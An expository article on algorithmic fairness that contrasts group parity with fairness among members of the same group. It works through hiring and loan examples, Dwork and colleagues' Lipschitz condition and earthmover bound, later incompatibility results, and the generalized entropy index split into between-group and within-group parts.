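# Fairness Between Groups and Fairness Within Groups in Algorithmic Decisions

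## What group parity measures, and what can go wrong inside a group

Banks, employers, universities and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a university place or bail. These models learn from past cases and give each new person a score, usually the estimated chance that they will repay, do the job well or stay out of trouble. Algorithmic fairness is the study of when such decisions are fair, and most of the research compares groups, such as women with men or Black defendants with white ones. A decision rule has group parity, also called between-group fairness, if some average, such as the acceptance rate or an error rate, is equal across groups. Within-group fairness concerns how members of the same group fare relative to each other.

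A decision rule can be fair between groups without being fair within them. Changing a rule to bring two groups closer together also changes who within each group receives a favorable decision, and some of those changes are hard to justify to the people affected. Whether the problem is parity itself or only certain ways of reaching it depends heavily on which kind of parity and which harm is meant, so this section begins with definitions.

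### The criteria

Here $R$ is a person's score, $D$ is the decision ($D=1$ is a yes), $Y$ is the outcome that matters ($Y=1$ if the person would repay, or do the job well) and $G$ is the person's group. The simplest decision rule accepts everyone whose score is above a cut-off $t$.

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal acceptance rates:

$$P(D=1 \mid G=a) = P(D=1 \mid G=b).$$

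The outcome $Y$ does not appear in this formula. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, drew the awkward consequence: if more people in one group would repay, statistical parity forbids even a perfect predictor, one that accepts exactly the people who would repay. They proposed two criteria that a perfect predictor always meets. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, meaning that people who would succeed have the same chance of a yes in both groups:

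$$P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=b).$$

Equalized odds requires this and also equal false positive rates, which is the same equation with $Y=0$.

Calibration starts from the score rather than the outcome. It requires that, among people with score $s$, a share $s$ have a positive outcome in each group: $P(Y=1 \mid R=s, G=a) = P(Y=1 \mid R=s, G=b) = s$. Predictive parity is a coarser criterion that ignores individual scores and requires only that the same share of accepted people succeed in each group.

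These criteria can conflict. In 2016 journalists criticized COMPAS, a tool that estimates for US courts whether a defendant will be arrested again, because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) showed why both sides could be right. A score can meet three conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate, that is, the same share of positives. The conditions are that the score is calibrated in each group, that future positives get the same average score in both groups, and that future negatives do too.

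All of these criteria concern averages or rates over a group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) instead proposed individual fairness, which requires a decision-maker to treat two people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. This requires a similarity metric, a function that gives the distance between two people for a given task. The formal version of individual fairness, the Lipschitz condition, lets two people's chances of an outcome differ by no more than that distance.

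### Twenty applicants for eight jobs

An employer has eight jobs and twenty applicants, ten from group A and ten from group B. The scores (invented for the example) run from 0 to 100 and are calibrated in both groups, so in each group, 70 percent of people who score 70 would do the job well.

- Group A: 90, 85, 80, 75, 70, 65, 50, 40, 30, 20
- Group B: 80, 65, 55, 50, 45, 40, 35, 30, 20, 10

A single cut-off at 60 fills the eight jobs with six people from A and two from B. The acceptance rates are 60 and 20 percent, far from statistical parity. The cut-off also violates equal opportunity. The scores add up to an expected 6.05 capable workers in A, of whom the employer hires 4.65, or 77 percent. In B the employer hires 1.45 out of 4.3, or 34 percent. So even with calibrated scores and one cut-off for everyone, a capable member of A is more than twice as likely to be hired as a capable member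 of B.

With eight jobs, statistical parity means four hires from each group. If the employer takes the top four from A, it still has to choose which four to take from B.

| Rule | Hires from A | Hires from B | Acceptance rates (A, B) | Expected good hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at 60 | top six | top two | 60%, 20% | 6.1 of 8 |
| Parity, B's top four | top four | 80, 65, 55, 50 | 40%, 40% | 5.8 of 8 |
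| Parity, four from B by lot | top four | any four | 40%, 40% | 5.0 of 8 |
| Parity, B's bottom four | top four | 35, 30, 20, 10 | 40%, 40% | 4.3 of 8 |
| Parity at two and two | top two | top two | 20%, 20% | 3.2 of 4 |

With eight jobs to fill, parity fixes how many people the employer chooses from each group, but not which people. An auditor who looks only at acceptance rates therefore cannot tell the three four-and-four versions apart. If the employer takes the top four from B, the two applicants who cleared the single cut-off are still hired, along with the next two. If it takes the bottom four, the two who cleared the cut-off lose out to people with far lower scores.

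Parity does not even require the employer to fill all eight posts. The employer could hire two people from each group and leave four posts empty. The acceptance rates would be equal, but four people in A would lose a job and nobody in B would gain one. Reaching parity by making some people worse off and no one better off is called levelling down.

Equal opportunity is harder to satisfy by hiring a group's weakest applicants, because it counts only capable people. A's top four make up 55 percent of A's expected capable workers. B's top four make up 58 percent of B's, but B's bottom four make up only 22 percent, so hiring A's top four and B's bottom four clearly fails the test. The true positive rate is still an average, though. If the employer instead hires the applicants in B with scores of 80, 65, 50 and 40, the two groups' rates match to within about a tenth of a percentage point, even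 though the applicant with 55 was passed over for two weaker ones.

Hardt and colleagues point out that a decision-maker with little training data on one group can easily, without intending to, select unqualified people from that group and qualified people from the other, at matching rates. A model that cannot rank B's applicants chooses among them almost at random. Under predictive parity, passing over the best candidates can also be profitable. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, simulated a bank that earns 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default. One group was a tenth the size of the other and repaid more often. The most profitable way to equalise the success rate among borrowers was to turn away the small group's best risks, since that cost less than raising the standard for the large group. This result does not carry over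 to statistical parity or to equal true or false positive rates. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) restates the established theorem that, under any of these criteria, the best rule for the decision-maker is a minimum cut-off in each group.

Debiasing methods in actual use also differ in whose decisions they change. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, trained models with several debiasing methods on each of five standard datasets, to similar accuracy and similar parity, and recorded whose decision each model changed compared with an unconstrained one. Of the people whose decision was changed by at least one method, fewer than 9 percent had it changed by all of them. This is a strict measure of agreement, because a single outlying method can lower the figure, but the overlap is still small.

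The total number of acceptances also varies. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, found that on the Adult dataset, a set of US records used to predict who has a high income, one debiasing method accepted 0.5 percent of people and another accepted 39.3 percent. The true share of high earners was 23.9 percent. Kim, Yu and Kim (2023), in *Within-Group Fairness*, found something like the two-and-two case in data on bank marketing and law students. Their parity-trained models closed the gap by moving both groups' acceptance rates in the same direction, although one would expect the low rate to rise and the high one to fall.

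### Five harms under one name

Researchers use "within-group unfairness", or words close to it, for at least five different things.

The most direct problem inside a group is that a parity constraint can reverse the order of two members. Kim and colleagues imagine two women who apply to a college. A model trained without the constraint puts the first woman's chance above one half and the second's below it. Training for parity reverses their positions, so the college admits the second and rejects the first. Baumann and colleagues similarly define within-group fairness as requiring that nobody who is accepted have a lower probability of success than anybody in the same group who is rejected. *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (2019) raises a similar concern about diversity quotas, and adds that the resulting unfairness may affect groups with lower scores most.

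Whether a reversal is a harm depends on whether the original order was right. Kim and colleagues assume that past prejudice has distorted comparisons between groups but not comparisons inside a group, and they concede that this assumption needs more debate. Goethals and colleagues allow that the data may be biased inside the group too, in which case reordering its members may be a correction.

Two members of a group who are alike, or nearly so, can also be treated differently. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, simulated a firm that had always hired on experience alone, where women averaged about 5 years and men 11. They then trained a group-blind rule, which does not take sex as an input, to bring the two hiring rates close together. The rule did this by using hair length as a proxy, a feature that partly reveals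 group membership. It rejected some short-haired women whom the firm would otherwise have hired, although hair length had nothing to do with the work.

Sometimes two similar people get different decisions by chance, as when the employer draws B's four hires by lot. Krco and colleagues trained each method ten times. On the Adult data, one method that builds the parity constraint into training changed the decision for 19 percent of people in an average run, but for only 0.06 percent in all ten runs. A deterministic method changed the decision for the same 11 percent every time. So the randomness came from the choice of method, and parity did not require it.

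A group's average can improve while benefits or errors become more unequal among its members. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, compare what each person gets with what that person deserves, and measure the spread with an inequality index from economics that splits into a between-group and a within-group part. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) reports the within-group part separately because gaps in true positive rates reflect only group averages. It finds that its method improves fairness without making treatment within groups more uneven.

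The members of a group can also be harmed together, by getting less accurate predictions or worse outcomes than before. Goethals and colleagues include here the warning by Mittelstadt and others that common debiasing methods can make every group worse off. This harm is not strictly about how members fare relative to each other, since they might all lose equally. For example, hiring two people from each group keeps the order intact within both groups, but four people in A still lose a job. The harm belongs on the list because comparing groups doesn't reveal it either.

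Finally, parity between large groups can hide gaps between their subgroups. A and B still have equal acceptance rates even if half of B's applicants are women and all four of B's hires are men. Dwork and colleagues noted that statistical parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets, and Speicher and colleagues give young white women and old Black men as examples of such subgroups.

Most studies measure only one of these harms, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for another. Kim and colleagues distinguish their notion from that of Speicher and colleagues because a model can preserve everyone's rank and still distribute benefits very unequally. Similarly, if a hospital finds that its risk model is less accurate for all patients after a parity correction, it can't conclude that any two patients changed places in the ranking. An experiment may also find many reversed ranks and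 no loss of accuracy.

### Similar people in different groups

Under the version of parity in which the employer takes the top four from each group, the applicants in A with scores of 70 and 65 lose the jobs that a single cut-off would have given them, and the applicants in B with 55 and 50 get jobs instead. The applicant with 70 may well feel wronged, but the complaint is about people in the other group. Within each group, everyone hired has a higher score than everyone passed over. Like any cut-off, each group's cut-off still separates applicants with nearly equal scores, such as 50 and 45 in B.

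Much of the literature on "individual versus group fairness" is about how group parity can require treating similar people from different groups differently. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, a survey by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), gives a short version of the argument. If predictions depend on group membership, removing that dependence requires an adjustment that itself uses group membership. For some original prediction, the adjustment must therefore give one result to a member of one group and a different result to a member of the other. Two people with identical features and identical original predictions then get different treatment, which breaks individual fairness. The argument is sound, but it only compares people from different groups and implies nothing about two members of the same group.

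Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure that achieves statistical parity while keeping the requirement of similar treatment within each group and relaxing it between groups. One of their reasons was that comparisons between members of different groups may be less reliable than comparisons within a group.

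## The 2012 counterexamples and theorems on treating similar people similarly

"Fairness Through Awareness," in which Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, circulated in late 2011 and appeared at a conference in 2012. It is a standard reference for the views that group parity wrongs individuals and that group and individual fairness are incompatible. Its results are narrower than either view. They show that parity allows bad treatment within a group, and that the conflict between parity and individual fairness arises between people in different groups.

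Dwork and colleagues started from a problem in online advertising. In 2010 *The Wall Street Journal* described how a tracking network sorted visitors to a website into 66 market segments, and how the bank Capital One used these segments to decide which credit card to show each visitor. This raised concerns about steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of a minority towards worse offers. Dwork and colleagues looked for a fairness guarantee that would hold whatever the bank was trying to achieve.

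### Parity with the wrong people

Statistical parity was an obvious candidate, and they rejected it with three cases in which parity holds and individuals still come off badly.

The mildest counterexample is called reduced utility. Suppose that the most talented students in a minority culture go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer who wants talent but knows only the majority's habits recruits people with a background in finance. Even if the employer hires at equal rates from both groups, a talented engineer from the minority can lose out to a weaker candidate from the same group. An employer who took group membership into account could avoid this mistake by recruiting engineers from the minority and finance students from the majority, still at equal rates.

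In the self-fulfilling prophecy, the employer deliberately picks unqualified members of the minority so that their failure will justify hiring fewer minority candidates later. Carelessness can have the same effect. Dwork and colleagues mention firms that invite enough minority candidates to interview because auditors count the interviews, but take less care to choose the best ones.

Subset targeting exploits the fact that parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subgroups. Suppose HIV-positive people are a protected group and an advertiser wants to avoid customers with AIDS. It puts everyone with AIDS into one category and adds enough HIV-negative people that the category holds the same share of HIV-negative people as of HIV-positive people, which satisfies parity. The advertiser then refuses to deal with anyone in that category. If people with AIDS are a small share of HIV-positive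 people, it loses only a small share of its other customers.

In all three cases parity permits the harm but doesn't cause it, because another rule with the same acceptance rates would hire the engineers, interview the best candidates or spread people with AIDS across the categories. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, argue that a decision-maker who chooses the most useful rule that satisfies parity has to select carefully in every group, however small. Their argument addresses carelessness, but not a decision-maker who wants the minority to fail or knows too little about the minority to select well.

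### The Lipschitz condition and the linear program

Dwork and colleagues therefore put their constraint on pairs of people instead of on averages. A rule $M$ gives each person $x$ a probability distribution $M_x$ over the possible outcomes, and $d(x,y)$ is the distance between two people for the task at hand. The Lipschitz condition is

$$\mathrm{TV}(M_x, M_y) \le d(x,y) \quad \text{for every pair } x, y.$$

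Here TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two people's probabilities for each outcome. For a yes-or-no decision with acceptance probability $p(x)$, the condition becomes $|p(x)-p(y)| \le d(x,y)$.

A rule that makes any distinctions will usually have to involve chance. Suppose that, for the employer with twenty applicants in the previous section, the distance between two applicants is the difference in their scores divided by 100. The cut-off at 60 fails the test, because the applicants in A with scores of 65 and 50 are only 0.15 apart, yet the first is certain to get a job and the second has no chance. If the applicant with 90 is certain to get a job, the applicant with 20 must have at least a 30 percent chance. Doubling all the distances would allow much sharper distinctions, so the metric's scale matters as well as the features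 it uses. Dwork and colleagues say that, with total variation, the scale should put very dissimilar people at a distance close to one. They also offer an alternative that compares the ratio of two people's chances instead of the difference, so that a 1 percent chance and a 5 percent chance count as far apart.

Many rules satisfy the condition, and the decision-maker can choose among them. It supplies a loss function $L$, where $L(x,1)$ is the cost of accepting person $x$ and $L(x,0)$ the cost of refusing. For $n$ people the best permitted rule solves

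$$\min_{p} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \big[\,p(x)L(x,1) + (1-p(x))L(x,0)\,\big]$$

$$\text{subject to } |p(x)-p(y)| \le d(x,y) \text{ and } 0 \le p(x) \le 1.$$

The objective and constraints are linear in the unknown chances $p(x)$, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The bank can choose any loss function, even a prejudiced one, but its decisions must still satisfy the constraints given by the metric, which is set from outside.

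The condition limits how far apart two people's chances may be but does not determine whose chance should be higher. For example, if scores run from 0 to 1, the condition allows accepting each person with probability equal to their score, or with probability one minus their score.

### How large a gap between groups the condition allows

Treating similar people similarly leads to similar acceptance rates only if the groups themselves are similar. Dwork and colleagues measure this with the earthmover distance, also known as the Wasserstein distance. Think of each group as a heap of earth spread out over the possible kinds of people. The earthmover distance is the smallest average distance over which one has to carry the earth to turn one heap into the other:

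$$d_{EM}(B,A) = \min_h \sum_{x,y} h(x,y)\,d(x,y).$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the share of earth that goes from $x$ to $y$. The shares leaving each point must add up to what group B has there, and the shares arriving must add up to what group A has there.

Suppose B has three members with scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, A has three with scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the distance between two people is the difference in their scores. Matching members by rank, lowest with lowest and so on, moves each score by 0.2, so the average move is 0.2. Leaving the two shared scores in place and moving 0.2 to 0.8 gives the same average, since 0.6 divided by three is 0.2, and no plan gives a lower one. When people differ only in a score, matching by rank always gives the lowest average. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) notes that this version of the distance between groups is the average absolute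 gap across ranks.

Suppose that $d$ is a metric (it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality) and never exceeds 1. Theorem 3.3 of the 2012 paper shows that the largest gap in acceptance rates that a Lipschitz rule can then produce between two groups equals the earthmover distance between them.

The gap can't be larger than the earthmover distance. Suppose the members of B are matched to members of A so that the average distance between matched people is as small as possible. Within each match, the two people's chances of acceptance differ by at most the distance between them, so the group averages differ by at most the average distance. Some rule reaches this bound, by linear programming duality. Finding the rule with the largest gap and finding the matching with the smallest average distance are dual problems with the same optimal value. In the example, accepting each person with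 probability equal to their score gives average chances of 0.4 in B and 0.6 in A, a gap of 0.2.

The theorem describes the worst case, so a particular Lipschitz rule may have a smaller gap or none. In the example, the two groups share the scores 0.4 and 0.6, so parity requires only that $p(0.2) = p(0.8)$. If chances never fall as scores rise, everyone must then have the same chance. Otherwise, there are other solutions, such as chances of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 for the four scores in ascending order. That rule satisfies both parity and the Lipschitz condition but gives the best member of A a lower chance than A's other two members. So requiring similar treatment for similar people, both across and within groups, doesn't by itself preserve the order within a group.

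### The loan advertisement

When the groups are far apart, combining parity with the full Lipschitz condition leaves very little choice in how to treat people. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with two loan advertisements, one of which offers better terms. The protected group B is 10 percent of the population, and everyone else is in group A. The metric, which reflects something like credit scores, divides people into two clusters that are very far apart, with the members of each cluster very close together. The low-credit cluster contains nine tenths of B and an equal number of people from A, who make up one tenth of A. Everyone else is in the high-credit cluster.

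Showing the better offer only to the high-credit cluster satisfies the Lipschitz condition. It reaches 90 percent of A and 10 percent of B.

Now add parity, and for simplicity treat the people within a cluster as identical. Let $p_0$ be the chance of seeing the better offer in the low-credit cluster and $p_1$ the chance in the high-credit cluster. Equal rates in the two groups require

$$0.9\,p_0 + 0.1\,p_1 = 0.1\,p_0 + 0.9\,p_1,$$

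which holds only if $p_0 = p_1$. Everyone must have the same chance of seeing the better offer, whatever their credit. This is perfectly equal treatment, but it ignores everything the lender cares about.

Without a parity requirement, a lender that dislikes B can replace the less attractive offer with an openly hostile message meant to drive customers away. The lender loses nine tenths of B and only one tenth of A, but still satisfies the Lipschitz condition because everyone in a cluster gets the same message. Dwork and colleagues therefore do not present individual fairness as a complete substitute for parity.

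### Fair affirmative action

Their way out, which they call fair affirmative action, keeps parity and relaxes the Lipschitz condition only between groups. It works as follows.

1. Assign each member of B a probability distribution over the members of A. Taken together, these distributions must cover A evenly, up to a small tolerance $\epsilon$. Similar members of B must get similar distributions. Within those limits, choose the assignment that keeps people as close as possible to those they are matched with.
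2. Adjust the loss function so that each member of A also carries the losses for the members of B matched with them.
3. Solve the linear program for A alone, using the adjusted losses.
4. Give each member of B the average treatment of the members of A in their distribution, weighted by the probabilities.

Proposition 4.1 shows that the result satisfies statistical parity up to $\epsilon$, because B's members are spread evenly over A and so get A's average treatment. The result also satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every pair within A and every pair within B. The linear program enforces the condition within A, and the first step ensures it within B, since averaging over two similar distributions cannot produce dissimilar outcomes. Proposition 4.2 bounds the average violation between groups by the matching distance from the first step.

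The three-against-three example shows what this can mean for the members of B. One might expect the first step to match equal ranks, 0.2 with 0.4 and so on. But two certain matches with different people are a total variation distance of 1 apart, and neighbours in B are only 0.2 apart, so the procedure rules this out. The best matching it permits is much more blurred. One optimal solution, with $\epsilon$ set to zero, is this:

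| Member of B | Matched with A's 0.4 | Matched with A's 0.6 | Matched with A's 0.8 | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8/15 | 1/3 | 2/15 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 2/15 | 1/3 | 8/15 | 0.68 |

The last column assumes that members of A have acceptance chances equal to their scores. Both groups then average 0.60, and the order inside B is intact, but the difference between the best and worst chances is 0.16 in B and 0.4 in A. Parity doesn't require this narrower range in B. Matching by rank would have given B chances of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which also satisfy parity and the Lipschitz condition inside each group. Under the procedure, the strongest member of B has a chance of 0.68 instead of 0.8, while the weakest has a higher chance than under matching by rank. The procedure is stricter than necessary here because it applies the similarity requirement to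 the matching itself, without taking into account that A's own rule will treat similar people similarly.

Without the matching step, however, parity and the Lipschitz condition within each group would still allow the order inside B to be completely reversed, as in the self-fulfilling prophecy. Members of A could have chances of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, while B's members at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 had chances of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Dwork and colleagues point out that deleting the requirement between groups would give less protection against a vendor who picks the wrong members of B, whereas their first step preserves the distances between the groups as far as possible.

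They also suggest changing the metric. If unequal access to resources has left potential in B undeveloped, then the strongest members of B may really resemble the strongest members of A, whatever their current scores. One can then look for a new metric that brings the groups close together while staying as near as possible to the old one. This changes the distances between groups but not those within each group, apart from possible rescaling.

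The founding paper gives examples in which parity holds but people within a group are harmed. It also gives a general construction that achieves parity while preserving the Lipschitz condition within every group, so parity allows this harm but does not make it inevitable.

### What later incompatibility results prove

In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that any violation of an individual fairness notion should leave finite evidence of unfairness. For the Lipschitz condition, that evidence is a pair of people whose treatment differs by more than the distance between them. One can therefore test any claim that parity and individual fairness conflict by finding such a pair and checking whether the two people belong to the same group.

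Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, correctly report that individual fairness guarantees parity only if the earthmover distance is small. Their further claim that the two notions cannot hold together if the groups differ greatly is too strong, because giving everybody the same chance always satisfies both. There may, however, be no useful rule that satisfies both, as in the loan example. They also describe fair affirmative action as achieving parity together with individual fairness inside each group, even when the groups are very different, so by their own account the conflict arises only for pairs of people from different groups.

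They also report an experiment by Zhou on the Adult income data. Zhou applied a disparate impact remover, a method that edits the data to bring groups closer to parity, and found that individual fairness fell more when the groups' attributes were further apart. It was also more likely to fall when the groups differed in their means than in their variances. The result fits the theory, but it doesn't show whether the fall in individual fairness occurred between groups or within them. Wu and colleagues describe the usual measure of individual fairness as comparing each person's label with the average label of their nearest neighbours on non-sensitive attributes. Those neighbours can come from either group, so a fall in such a measure may reflect differences between groups, within them or both.

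The argument by Benítez-Peña and colleagues from the previous section is easier to check because it uses a specific pair, two people from different groups with the same original prediction. In the formal version, the distance between them is zero, so the allowed difference in treatment, which is a constant times that distance, is zero whatever the constant.

Their review also says that some metric-based methods can guarantee parity through individual fairness, for example when groups occupy well-separated regions of the feature space. This conflicts with Theorem 3.3. The further apart the groups are, the larger the earthmover distance between them, and the larger the gap a Lipschitz rule may produce. In the loan example, which has almost exactly this structure, the Lipschitz condition permits a gap of 80 percentage points. The review's other example is sounder. If a disparity comes mostly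 from treating near-identical people differently, enforcing the Lipschitz condition will reduce it.

Xu and Strohmer give the most complete formal treatment. They study numerical predictions, such as a student's future grade average, and look for the correction that achieves exact parity with the smallest mean squared change. With one score and two groups of equal size, this correction averages the two groups' predictions at each percentile and gives the result to everyone at that percentile of either group. A woman at the 70th percentile of women and a man at the 70th percentile of men therefore get the same corrected prediction. Xu and Strohmer describe this as a shift from absolute similarity, based on a person's position in the whole population, to relative similarity, based on position in one's own group.

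Whether this solution is compatible with individual fairness depends on the definition. Xu and Strohmer prove that, unless the original predictions already had parity, the solution violates the Lipschitz condition, as does every partial correction on the best trade-off curve between parity and squared change. This holds even if the condition allows differences of $K$ times the distance, for any finite $K$. The proof again compares two people from different groups with equal original predictions. Adding random noise doesn't remove the conflict if the noise averages to zero, since the expected predictions still differ, or if it has the same distribution in both groups.

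They obtain compatibility under a looser definition, which requires only that people less than $\epsilon$ apart get results less than $\delta$ apart. Two identical people from different groups may then get different predictions, as long as the difference stays below $\delta$. Let $m$ be the largest change that the correction makes to anyone's prediction. Two people who start less than $\epsilon$ apart can each move by at most $m$, so they end up less than $\epsilon + 2m$ apart. The optimal correction therefore passes whenever

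$$m \le \frac{\delta - \epsilon}{2}.$$

In the three-against-three example, the correction raises B by 0.1 and lowers A by 0.1, so $\delta$ must exceed $\epsilon$ by at least 0.2. If the permitted difference is smaller than the condition requires, the correction can still go part of the way to parity. For example, with half the required allowance, the guarantee covers the first half of the trade-off curve.

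These guarantees can be weak in practice. Xu and Strohmer used linear regression to predict the grades of 20,454 law students, with white and non-white students as the two groups. Their upper bound for $m$ was 0.959, so the guarantee at full parity requires $\delta$ to exceed $\epsilon$ by about 1.92. The bound is pessimistic because it adds the largest shift to the largest possible stretch. Even so, similar students gain little from a guarantee that their predictions will differ by less than about two points on the prediction scale.

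The looser definition can also miss a problem within a group. Suppose B's scores are 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 and A's are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Averaging by rank gives both groups 0.345, 0.5 and 0.655. The order in B is unchanged, but members who were 0.01 apart are now 0.155 apart. This satisfies the looser definition if $\delta$ exceeds $\epsilon$ by 0.29, but it violates the Lipschitz condition within B. In this example, the most accurate way to reach parity treats nearly equal members of B quite differently. Parity doesn't require this, because the correction could instead compress A's predictions into B's narrow range. That would keep similar members of B close together but remove most of the differences between A's predictions.

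Preserving the order of people within a group is easier than keeping the predictions for similar people close together. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* includes a lemma on sorting the adjusted predictions in each group to match the original ranking. Sorting never moves the two groups' distributions further apart, and under a standard condition on the cost function it never increases the prediction loss. For numerical predictions of this kind, reversing the order of two members of a group therefore improves neither parity nor accuracy.

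### Identical treatment and the choice of metric

Giving everybody the same outcome always satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives the example of a college admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant. The system treats similar people similarly, but applicants who could have succeeded at college still have a legitimate complaint. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that such rules always pass, and rely on the loss function to select a more useful rule. This works if the decision-maker's losses reflect merit and the metric allows people to be treated differently. In the loan example with parity, no loss function helps, because the only permitted rules treat everyone identically.

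The objection also applies within a group. In the earlier hiring example, filling B's four places by lot gives each of B's ten applicants a 40 percent chance, which satisfies the Lipschitz condition within B. Hiring B's top four violates it, because the applicant with 50 is certain to be hired and the applicant with 45 is certain to be rejected. Yet the lottery is expected to yield fewer good hires, and most people would think it less fair to the applicant with 80. Anyone concerned with the order within a group needs to add a requirement about order to the Lipschitz condition.

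The harder objection is that everything depends on the metric. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) points out that the definition moves the responsibility for fairness from the predictor to the metric. If the metric uses group membership, directly or through a proxy, a rule can satisfy the condition and still discriminate. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) adds that people have to define similarity for each context and may bring their own biases to it. In the Harvard lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning*, de Raaij (2026) observes that it is often unclear which features should count, and that some are subject to legal restrictions and ethical concerns. Fleisher goes further and argues that a metric presupposes the moral judgments that a definition of fairness was supposed to provide.

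Dwork and colleagues knew that the metric was among the most challenging parts of their framework. They wanted it to be public and open to revision, and imagined that a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. Where the truth about similarity is unknown, they would accept society's best current approximation. They also observed that institutions already use metrics without calling them that. Lenders use credit scores, and colleges combine grades with test results, sometimes adding points for disadvantaged students. Making these metrics explicit would at least let people argue about them.

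One could also ask experts to judge how similar selected pairs of people are and work out the remaining distances from their answers. Dwork and colleagues thought that existing machine learning techniques could do part of this work, particularly for two people in the same group. They expected that comparing people in different groups would require human insight and knowledge of the field.

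## Splitting total unfairness into a between-group and a within-group part

A rule either satisfies the Lipschitz condition or fails it. Speicher and colleagues wanted a number instead, so that someone choosing between two unfair algorithms can tell which is more unfair. They take one of the measures economists have long used for income inequality and apply it to an algorithm's decisions, replacing income with "benefit". This requires no similarity metric.

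### The index

With $D_i$ as the decision about person $i$ and $Y_i$ as the true label, which Speicher and colleagues take to be the decision the person deserves, the benefit is

$$b_i = D_i - Y_i + 1.$$

A correct decision gives a benefit of 1, a wrongful rejection 0 and a wrongful acceptance 2. These values include an added 1 because a wrongful rejection would otherwise have a benefit of −1, and many inequality indices don't work with negative values.

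The generalized entropy index is a family of measures with an adjustable exponent. With exponent 2, the one used in the experiments, it is

$$E = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(\frac{b_i}{\mu}\right)^2 - 1\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the average benefit. This equals the variance of the benefits divided by twice the square of their average. It is zero if everyone has the same benefit, and it falls if some benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their positions. Copying the whole population or doubling every benefit leaves it unchanged. In 1980 the economist Anthony Shorrocks showed that, among smooth indices with these properties, only this family splits additively into groups. The better-known Gini index does not.

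For groups $g$ with $n_g$ members, average benefit $\mu_g$ and internal index $E_g$, the split is

$$E = \underbrace{\frac{1}{2}\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\left[\left(\frac{\mu_g}{\mu}\right)^2 - 1\right]}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\left(\frac{\mu_g}{\mu}\right)^2 E_g}_{\text{within groups}}.$$

The between-group part is the value the index would have if everyone received their group's average benefit. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group, with weights that grow with the square of the group's average benefit. The same inequality therefore counts for less in a group with a low average benefit than in one with a high average benefit.

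Recent papers that use this split include Dentcheva and Tian's *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (2026) and *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026).

### Ten people and two classifiers

Speicher and colleagues illustrate the index with two classifiers, C1 and C2, and ten people in three groups. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

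| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved decisions | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Decisions under C1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Benefits under C1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Decisions under C2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Benefits under C2 | 0, 2 | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 1, 1 |

The average benefit is 1 under both classifiers. Under C1 the squared benefits add up to 14, so the index is $(14-10)/20 = 0.2$. The group averages are 1, 1.25 and 0.75. If everyone received their group's average, the squares would add up to 10.5, so the between-group part is 0.025 and the within-group part is the remaining 0.175. Most of that, 0.1375, comes from group 2. Groups 2 and 3 are the same size, but because group 2 has a higher average benefit, its internal inequality has nearly three times the weight of group 3's.

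Under C2 the squares add up to 16, and the index is 0.3. All three groups average exactly 1, so the between-group part is zero and the within-group part is the full 0.3. By this measure, C2 is perfectly fair between groups but more unfair overall than C1.

The table shows why. C2 accepts exactly as many people from each group as deserve it (one, one and three), but most of them are the wrong people. In group 1, both decisions are wrong. Equal averages don't require these errors, since a classifier that accepted the same number from each group but chose the right people would also have equal averages, and its total unfairness would be zero.

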